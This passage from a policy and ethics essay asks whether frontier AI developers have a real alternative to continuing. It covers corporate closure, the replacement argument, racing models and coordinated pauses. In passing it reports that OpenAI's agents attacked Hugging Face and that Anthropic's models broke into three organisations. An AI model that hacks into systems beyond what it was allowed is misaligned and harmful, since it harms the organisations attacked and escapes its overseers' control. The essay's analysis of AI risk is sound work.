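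If the directors had held firm, they might have been left with an almost empty company while its former staff rebuilt its models at Microsoft. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella boasted in 2023 that it had "the people", "the compute" and "the data", and when a lawyer asked him about this period at the trial, he said of the technology, "It all just doesn't disappear." The move would have taken time, and we don't know how many people would have gone. But closing a company is easier than eliminating its capability, especially when a rich partner has a copy of the technology and wants to hire the staff.

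A planned closure could go better. OpenAI's directors had no plan for keeping the researchers, and Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. A board that intended to close its company could first try to buy back its partners' licences and win over its senior researchers. OpenAI has since made a planned closure harder. Its early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, but Piedmont Exedra reports that the 2025 restructuring added those rights.

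### Cruise and DuPont

Companies in other industries have given up dangerous products. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Two months later it cut about half of Cruise's staff and moved most of the rest to work on its driver-assistance systems.

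General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, largely because robotaxis were expensive and competition was increasing. It was able to write off an enormous investment in AI and carry on, but it still had cars to sell. Google would be in roughly the same position if it shut DeepMind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on. Closing Cruise also took its taxis off the streets, which protected the people they might have hit, even though its competitor Waymo kept expanding. Closing an AI developer would likewise protect people from its own models, but not from a rival's model, which could cause damage anywhere in the world.

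DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reliable evidence showed that they endangered health. In early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not yet justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

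DuPont phased out its production of CFCs gradually. It aimed to finish by about the end of the century, which gave customers time to replace their equipment. It later brought the date forward to the end of 1994, but the US Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could keep getting their car air conditioners serviced. This is a useful precedent for a developer whose customers would suffer if it switched off its models at once.

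The comparison also fails in other ways. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell substitutes for them. Many governments had also signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, so DuPont knew its competitors would face restrictions too. A frontier developer that closed would have no substitute to sell, and no treaty yet limits its rivals. DuPont's example is better evidence that a firm can abandon a harmful product line than that a firm can be expected to close.

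### Does a company's survival matter in itself?

Duress usually involves a threat of death or serious injury. A company can close without physical harm to its staff or shareholders. If someone says that a company's survival justifies endangering other people, we need to know what makes its survival valuable.

The usual view is that a company matters only because it matters to people. It pays wages, makes useful things, earns money for its owners and gives some of its staff a sense of purpose. On this view, if everyone connected with it got an equally good job, investment or product elsewhere on the day it closed, nothing of value would be lost except perhaps some people's attachment to it, and closing it would not wrong the company itself.

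Kendy Hess argues that a corporation can be an agent in its own right, because it can have commitments that guide what it does and that differ from those of the people who work there. For example, a bank might keep lending cautiously for decades after all of its original managers have left, even if most of the present ones would personally prefer to take more risks. In *If You Tickle Us* (2013), Hess argues that such corporations can be moral agents, and so have obligations, without being persons.

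In *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (2019), Kenneth Silver argues that people who accept that corporations are agents should also accept that corporations deserve some moral consideration of their own, beyond what we owe to their members. If something can be well or badly off just because it has aims that can succeed or fail, then a company that fails may be worse off even if none of its members are.

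The obvious reply is that a company feels nothing when it closes, even if its employees are miserable. Anyone who thinks that only beings with experiences can be harmed will reject Silver's conclusion, or treat it as a reason to doubt that companies are agents in the sense that matters. Their view seems more plausible than Silver's, though Silver is right that it needs an argument and that agency alone doesn't settle the question.

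An AI developer would gain little even if Silver were right. Suppose a company's survival mattered as much as a human life. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, even from someone who would have been killed for refusing. Training a frontier model is not murder, but if the threat of death can't excuse killing someone, the threat of closure can hardly excuse exposing millions of people to a serious risk of death.

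Treating the company as an agent might even count in favour of closing it. If a company has commitments of its own, it can be committed to something more important than its survival. If carrying on would betray OpenAI's mission, for example, respecting the company would mean letting it end, which is close to what Toner said.

### Who would lose what?

Closing a frontier developer would hurt a lot of people. Employees would lose their jobs and shares. The best researchers would quickly find work, as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's entire staff suggests. Some founders would lose fortunes, but those losses deserve little sympathy. The American Bazaar reports that Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. A receptionist or a contractor who checks the model's answers would have a harder time. The company can help such people a great deal with severance pay, and it should set that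 money aside before spending its cash on anything else.

Investors would lose much more in total. At its share price in early December 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $2 trillion, and shareholders would get little or nothing back if suppliers' claims used up its cash. But unlike the people endangered by the company's models, shareholders agreed to take a risk, in the hope of a profit.

Closing could also hurt people who aren't shareholders. Suppliers have borrowed money to build data centres for these companies, and if one of their largest customers suddenly closed, lenders might panic and set off a recession in which people with no connection to AI lose their jobs. This is a strong argument for closing gradually and settling with suppliers first. If a sudden closure would cause a severe financial crisis, that might justify keeping the existing business going for longer, but it wouldn't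 justify training a more dangerous model in the meantime.

Customers would mostly lose time and money. A software company that has to change models might struggle for a few months. The loss could be much more serious for someone who relies on an AI system to communicate because of a disability, and the AI company should not switch off the service until that person has an adequate replacement.

The people who would have benefited from future models have the strongest claim against closing the company. Suppose its next model would make a new drug available six months sooner, and the drug would save 100,000 lives a year. If nobody else could do the same work, closing the company would lead to about 50,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

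The company has to weigh those lives against the lives that closing might save. If closing reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 10,000, it would save an average of 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. Closing might not reduce the chance at all, depending on what rivals did. These numbers are invented, and different ones could favor continuing, but a large medical benefit need not outweigh even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

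It also matters that by continuing, the company would be endangering people, whereas by closing, it would be failing to help patients. Most of us think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy man to save two patients with his organs, although some philosophers disagree. The AI case is less clear because the patients and the people in danger are often the same. A woman with cancer might accept some risk of catastrophe for a cure, but her healthy neighbour might not, and neither has given a company the authority to decide for both.

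A company may provide some of the benefits without building general frontier models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped medical researchers a great deal, though it can't write software or break into computers. If a narrower system could provide most of the benefits, the lives it would save are a reason to build it instead of a general model.

The company must also make consistent assumptions about what its rivals can do. If they would soon produce the same drug, most of those 50,000 lives would still be saved after it closed. If they are too far behind to produce the drug, they are probably also too far behind to recreate the closed company's most dangerous abilities for a while, so closing would achieve more. There could be exceptions, such as a rival that is good at building models that hack computers but poor at medicine. But a company that assumes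 its rivals would easily recreate the danger and never the benefits needs to explain why.

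## If rivals carry on, is stopping still an alternative?

AI developers often say that stopping would achieve nothing because their rivals would build the same systems anyway. This is the replacement argument. As a defence of staying at the frontier, it has four steps:

1. If the firm stopped, its rivals would go on building frontier models.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the firm.
3. So the world is safer with the firm at the frontier than without it.
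4. So stopping wouldn't prevent the harm, and it is no alternative for a firm that is trying to protect the public.

The last step is sound if the third is true, because under necessity an alternative has to prevent the greater harm. But the third doesn't follow from the first two, because a firm can be more careful than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous if its presence makes them hurry.

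### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has set out the argument more fully than any other developer and has changed its own rules because of it. In September 2023 it published a policy for handling catastrophic risks, which promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted those words back to the company three years later, in a letter reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The policy was the first framework of its kind from any company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

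Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. The company now separates what it expects to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful work on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

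In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also explained that one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy would eventually have required. The research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer that promised to stop until it had such protection might therefore never have been able to resume.

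People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, readers argued over whether the original pledge was a promise to pause even if rivals did not. One reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments that contained no exception for cases where rivals kept going, and thought it would be strange to infer one. But the description also included a warning that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

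Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait until it matches them. It has no duty to stop in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most likely situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

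The new policy makes the replacement argument harder to use casually. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to get governments to act. A court would want similar evidence from someone pleading necessity, although Anthropic will be judging its own case. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision.

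In June 2026 the company softened its position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expects that Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a pause by one company is "achievable immediately" but "accomplishes much less", because it would only change who was in front. Anthropic therefore accepts that it could stop. Achieving little is also a much weaker objection than making the world less safe, which the company had warned of in February.

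### Would rivals carry on?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

The record mostly supports him. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) points out that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer paused. Far more money is also at stake now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on investors' belief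 in AI.

It also matters how fast rivals would carry on, since even a small slowdown counts. A leading developer gives its rivals methods to copy, answers to train on and a reason to tell investors that they must spend more. If it stops, they have less to copy and less pressure to spend. But if it closes, they can also take its customers and rent the computers it used. Losing a leader to follow would slow rivals and gaining its customers and computers would speed them up, but nobody has measured these effects. A developer that only pauses training keeps its computers and most of its customers for a while, so it helps its rivals less than one that closes.

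Even a short delay may be valuable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a leader who delays the field by two months has achieved something. The heads of other firms might also change their minds, as Anthropic's head, Amodei, did. He had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but eight months later, in September 2026, he called for one because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

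If one American company stopped alone, a Chinese developer would not usually take first place, because the company's nearest rivals are mostly American, but a general American pause might have that effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed restricting China's supply of chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could "spend" on building more carefully. Mowshowitz goes further in thezvi, arguing that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the risk if China is the only worry.

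### Are the rivals less careful?

Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. At most one of these beliefs can be true. If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, OpenAI can't defend staying in the race by saying that a less careful developer would take its place, unless it means a developer other than Anthropic.

Anthropic has the best claim to being safer than its rivals. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded the main developers on safety and gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+. Anthropic was also the first to promise outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But OpenAI was close behind with a C, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations in 2026.

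A firm deciding whether to stop also has to compare itself with the company that would take the lead in its place, because it can easily look indispensable next to the worst company in the industry. Anthropic warns about the developers with the weakest protections, but if it stopped tomorrow, the new leader would most likely be OpenAI or Google.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for the third step is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". By this he means that a company can show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity will then push other companies to adopt them. He says he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

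There is evidence that this works. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law. After Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, OpenAI made a similar promise, though Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators everything it promised. But in the February post, Anthropic admitted that other parts of the plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the federal government did little.

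Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. A company has more influence on its rivals' practices if it leads, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't consider the trade worthwhile. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could let another company lead and keep part of the benefit while accelerating the field less.

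A company that weakens its safety commitments can also lead competitors to weaken theirs. OpenAI and Meta both promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk and they couldn't make it safe. If they made those promises because Anthropic had made similar ones, they may drop them now that Anthropic has withdrawn one of its own.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful firm has a 30% chance of being the first to build a very powerful AI, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it is first. There is a 70% chance that a rival is first instead, and a 20% chance that the rival then causes a disaster.

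If the firm stays, the total risk is 17% (30% of 10% plus 70% of 20%). If it leaves and nothing else changes, a rival is certain to be first and the risk is 20%. Staying therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points.

But its departure may change how the rivals behave. If they feel less pressure and take more time, so that their risk falls below 17%, the world is safer without the firm. If they become more careless because nobody is setting them a good example, its departure does more harm than first calculated.

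| What the careful firm does | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 20% | 17% |
| Leaves, and rivals don't change | 20% | 20% |
| Leaves, and the race slows down | 15% | 15% |
| Leaves, and rivals get more careless | 24% | 24% |
| Pauses, then returns with safer methods | 20% | 16.8% |

In the last row, the pause reduces the firm's chance of being first from 30% to 20%, but the firm uses the time to cut its own risk from 10% to 4%. The total risk is then slightly lower than if it had kept racing, even though its rivals haven't slowed down or learned anything from it. If they adopted its methods, the risk would fall further. So the replacement argument might be sound against closing and still fail against a pause.

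The gain from staying is the firm's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between its risk and its rivals'. If the chance is only 10% and the difference is ten percentage points, staying reduces the risk by one point, and leaving would be better if rivals then became only slightly more careful. The argument for staying is therefore strongest for a leader that is much safer than everyone else, and weak for a developer in fourth place with average safety practices.

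### More racers, more danger?

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry affects risk. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster becomes. The teams also have some degree of "enmity". At the highest level of enmity, a team thinks that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

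Suppose enmity is at its highest and every team knows how skilled the others are. The leader can take some care, but if it takes too much, the runner-up will cut corners to overtake it. The most care the leader can take without being overtaken equals the gap in skill between the two. If skill and care both run from 0 to 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it will choose a care level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster will be 70%. When skills are spread at random, the average gap is a third with two teams, so the average risk is 67%. With five teams, the average gap is a sixth and the risk is 83%.

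The effect on risk depends heavily on which team leaves. If the runner-up drops out of a race of five, the average gap between the leader and its nearest rival doubles, and the risk falls to 67%. If the leader drops out, the old runner-up takes the lead with an average gap no bigger than before, so the risk stays at 83%. The risk also stays at 83% if one of the last three drops out. The paper therefore gives a close second the best reason to stop, and people who cite it to show that every developer should leave are reading too much into it.

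The paper also finds an exception. Extra teams can make the outcome safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. More surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which counts against the hope that openness will calm the race.

The model is deliberately simple. All the teams have the same attitude to risk, so it leaves out the careful firm that the replacement argument assumes. There is a single winner, no government, and no way for one team to frighten the others into slowing down. The model is good evidence that having many teams at the front is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic lowers the risk by being one of them.

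### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Some philosophers would object to the replacement argument even if the expected consequences supported it. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses the job, it will go to a man who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

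A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer was probably wrong and, even if right, not obviously right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for everything we could have stopped others from doing. If George must do whatever offsets other people's plans, his own convictions hardly count.

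George has a better case for taking his job than a frontier developer has for building its next model. He would fill a post that already exists, and could work slowly, whereas Anthropic's founders created a new laboratory, and Amodei accepts that being in the lead speeds up the field. His colleague's argument would fail if George's arrival led a second weapons laboratory to double its staff.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines the excuse in its title. People who say this may mean that their share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the difference one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover thought it absurd to count each bandit's contribution as nothing. In the same way, a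 developer that adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe can't count that as zero just because other developers add more.

People may also mean that somebody else would do exactly the same thing in their place. Glover took this argument more seriously. If it is true, someone who cares only about results has to look for indirect effects, such as whether refusing would encourage others to refuse.

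Many of us feel that this isn't enough. If a man tells a shopkeeper that he wants a gun to kill his wife, the shopkeeper can't justify selling him one by pointing out that the shop across the road would do it anyway. We might judge the shopkeeper differently if he sold the man a gun that he knew was much less likely to fire than the other shop's. The careful developer claims to be doing something similar, and in the worked example its AI is half as likely to cause the harm.

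By staying in the race, the firm in the example causes a disaster itself in 3% of cases and prevents rivals from causing one in 6%. It resembles the surgeon who may not kill one healthy man to save two patients, except that the surgeon's victim loses everything for the sake of strangers. In the firm's case, the same people face the danger either way, and staying lowers each person's risk from 20% to 17%. If the numbers were right, everyone at risk would have a reason to want the firm to stay. So the replacement argument can, in principle, justify building something dangerous.

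A firm can justify staying on these grounds only if it actually lowers the risk, in this case from 20% to 17%. If it were just as dangerous as its rivals, the total would be 20% whether it stayed or left, and by staying it would take a 6% chance of causing a disaster itself without making anybody safer. Nobody has asked the public to accept even the 17%, and the firm that supplies the numbers stands to make a fortune if people believe them. We should therefore want much better evidence than its own opinion of its rivals.

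### Which plea does this support?

The replacement argument, if sound, supports the protective plea but not the financial one. Competition explains why a company would lose money by stopping, but the loss doesn't matter more just because a competitor would earn the money instead. A factory owner who dumps poison in a river can't justify it by pointing to the profits of the factory upstream.

A developer that says it is in the race only to make it safer has to limit itself to actions that reduce the risk to the public. Those might include training a model as good as its rivals' so that it can study how such models fail. Starting a price war or selling the model to a careless competitor would be much harder to defend. The developer also has to look for ways to make the race safer without taking part in it.

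### Promising to stop if others do

A developer unwilling to stop alone can publicly promise to stop if its rivals do. Anthropic went some way towards this in June, but it said only that it expected to pause, and its conditions are demanding. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic itself points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

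Conditional promises can also be kept without anyone stopping, if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped. A better promise would name a date and a list of companies. Anthropic could say that it will stop on 1 March for six months if OpenAI and Google have signed the same promise by then. Crowdfunding websites use the same principle when they take nobody's money unless enough people pledge. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could check whether it kept its promise.

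Readers of the June essay wanted something firmer too. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *When AI builds itself*, one reader suggested that Anthropic could give outsiders the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everybody. This is a fair question, since Amodei in November called pausing "undesirable" as well as "infeasible", partly because of the benefits AI would bring. If he would oppose even a universal pause, rivals are not his real reason for carrying on.

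### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and the other developers would be told so they could pause work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

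The scheme addresses the replacement argument because the rivals stop too. It also ties the pause to a particular discovery, so nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is in general. Its main weakness is that it relies on tests. Anthropic found that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that wanted to keep going would exploit any ambiguity.

American competition law is another obstacle. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is one of these, and a pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead explains how the risk varies with the design:

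- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it without considering its benefits.

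Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they are also the best proof that the companies made an agreement. A company that lost an antitrust case over the agreement could owe three times the damage it had caused, so lawyers might well advise a company against signing even if they thought it would probably win.

Competition law gives developers a good excuse for not making a pact with rivals, but not for continuing to train dangerous models, because it doesn't stop anyone from pausing alone. It also gives developers a reason to ask for a change in the law. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the US government can approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from competition claims. His proposed consortium would fund independent testing and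 enforce coordinated delays.

### The July letter and lobbying

In July 2026 researchers at the leading companies joined others in signing "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter. They warned of a "real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" AI systems. They wanted governments and companies to build the means of slowing down in case they were needed, but didn't ask anyone to pause immediately.

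Some signatories wanted more. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, a figure he called very approximate. Their employers say competition forces the companies to continue. The signatures show that many of the people doing the work would welcome a way out, which should make an agreement easier to reach.

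A binding law would be better than any of these arrangements. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and no American developer could gain by refusing. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an essay that month, he conceded that the milder measures Anthropic had previously supported, such as transparency laws and export controls, "are not enough". In November he also called for a legal limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build their successors.

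Lobbying doesn't make anyone safer until legislators act, so a company can't treat it as a substitute for stopping. But a company that says only its rivals prevent it from stopping ought to lobby hard for a law that would stop every company, including itself. If it asked only for rules it already followed, those rules would slow down only its rivals.

### Would a leader's halt raise the alarm?

The replacement argument has so far assumed that rivals would barely react if the leader stopped. Some people think a halt would change the minds of those rivals, or of governments that could compel them. This proposal is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is also in favour. In *Dario Amodei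 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Häggström dismisses smaller measures. He calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model in its research gives humanity 84 more days.

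If a company stopped and gave up tens of billions of dollars in revenue, its warning would be much harder to dismiss than a signed letter. Anyone can sign a letter, and people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to advertise their products. Stopping would also make it easier for other companies to stop. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that continuing is irrational for anyone, and that when one laboratory stops, stopping becomes more acceptable for the next. In August, Mowshowitz wasn't yet persuaded that things were that bad, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

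One objection is that people might not believe the company's warning. OpenAI's directors gave only a vague explanation when they dismissed Altman in 2023, and staff and investors sided with him. A company that halted would need to show the evidence behind its decision, ideally to outside evaluators who could confirm it. That may be difficult if competitors could also learn from the evidence how to build the dangerous model. If the company halted without specific evidence, its rivals would say that it had lost its nerve or run out of ideas.

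Another objection is that if Anthropic stopped in January and nothing terrible happened by June, people would pay less attention to the next warning. Anthropic would also lose influence, because ministers return a chief executive's calls partly because his company is at the frontier. And a company without frontier models can't study how they go wrong. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because the company would still have its existing models, and Amodei himself calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

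The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about whether rivals would stop if a firm paused to warn of a serious danger. Anthropic's six-week delay, for instance, followed no particular incident and came with a restart date, so it gave other firms little reason to stop.

In the worked example, the risk is 17% if the careful firm stays and 20% if it leaves for good without prompting a coordinated slowdown. Suppose its departure might serve as an alarm that does prompt one, cutting the risk to 5%. Leaving is then better than staying if the alarm has more than a one-in-five chance of working. That is a lot to expect from one company's departure, and someone who puts the chance at 5% should oppose leaving.

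A temporary halt needs a much lower chance of success than a permanent one to be worthwhile. Suppose the firm stops for six months and returns to the race if nobody follows. Because it has fallen behind, its chance of being first drops from 30% to 20%, and the total risk is 18%, one percentage point higher than if it had never stopped. If the halt works as an alarm, the risk falls to 5%, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 8%. Anthropic has enough money to stop for a year and come back. To argue that its rivals make even this pointless, it would have to be very confident that nobody would follow.

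## What does refusing an available alternative show?

A company's refusal of an available alternative is weaker evidence of its motives than it looks, and some refusals are hardly evidence at all. For example, no leading developer has stopped for six months to see whether its rivals would follow, although at least one could afford to. Critics often conclude that the companies talk about dangerous rivals to cover their own greed, and they may be right about some companies.

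### Why a company might refuse

A developer that refuses to pause, sell or close might have any of these reasons:

- Its leaders want the profit, or the power that will come with the best AI.
- They doubt that their systems are very dangerous.
- They sincerely accept the replacement argument and think the public is safer with them in the race.
- They have never seriously considered the option.
- They would like to stop but could not take their staff and investors with them.

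Several of these can be true at once. A founder who stands to make billions may find the replacement argument easier to believe, and may repeat it sincerely.

A board that has never worked out the consequences of a pause doesn't know whether it had an alternative, so it can't honestly say it had none. Leaders whose staff won't support them have a better explanation, which OpenAI's directors could have given in 2023. Anthropic's founders can't easily blame investors, because investors can't outvote them. How their staff would react is harder to predict. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and two current employees publicly agreed with his warning, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. But Lotz mentions a report that some employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent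 systems. Amodei disputed that report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

Close observers of these companies have interpreted the same conduct in opposite ways. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Albergotti also cites the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks the staff are genuinely worried but the company is still hypocritical, because it makes building AI look acceptable for everyone.

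### Sen's criticism of revealed preference

Economists once hoped to avoid arguments about motive by inferring people's preferences from their choices alone. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, which became known as revealed preference, in 1938. By this reasoning, a woman who takes an apple when she could have had an orange prefers the apple.

The economist Amartya Sen spent decades criticising this idea. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he imagined a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she leaves it because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Someone who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple.

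Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from what he called commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off. So we can't infer people's interests from their choices. One chief executive might keep building AI because he wants to win, while another might long to return to university research but stay because he thinks it is his duty.

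A choice also depends on what the chooser believes the options are. Suppose we think a company would lose six weeks of work by pausing, while its founder thinks a pause would let a reckless rival control the future. His refusal to pause is then better evidence of what he expects from the rival than of how much he cares about the public.

Sen thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people's motives from what they say, and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from what they do. We should therefore ask companies for their reasons and check the answers against other evidence, including choices that a company with different reasons would probably not have made.

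### Which refusals are informative?

An invented example shows why some choices tell us more than others. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers are sincere, meaning they stay in the race only because they think this protects the public. The other 100 are driven by profit.

Suppose 100 sincere developers and 100 profit-driven ones are all asked to close. Of the sincere developers, 90 refuse because they expect a worse company to take their place. Of the profit-driven ones, 95 refuse. If we know only that a developer refused, the probability that it is profit-driven is 95 out of 185, or 51%. It was 50% before the request, so we have learned almost nothing about its motives.

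Suppose someone asks all the developers to publish the conditions under which they would stop, which takes little effort. Only 20 of the sincere developers refuse, but 80 of the profit-driven ones do, because they don't want anyone to hold them to an answer. A developer that refuses is now 80% likely to be profit-driven.

The table adds a third request, for an expensive three-month pause.

| Request | Sincere developers that refuse | Profit-driven developers that refuse | Chance that one which refuses is profit-driven | Chance that one which agrees is profit-driven |
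|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the company | 90% | 95% | 51% | 33% |
| Pause for three months at great cost | 60% | 95% | 61% | 11% |
| Publish stopping conditions | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A refusal is most informative when the step would do the company little harm, because a sincere company would have little reason to refuse it. The opposite holds for an agreement, which is most informative when the company expects the step to do it real harm. A pause may not meet that condition. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, and a company that expects investors to like a pause might pause purely to please them.

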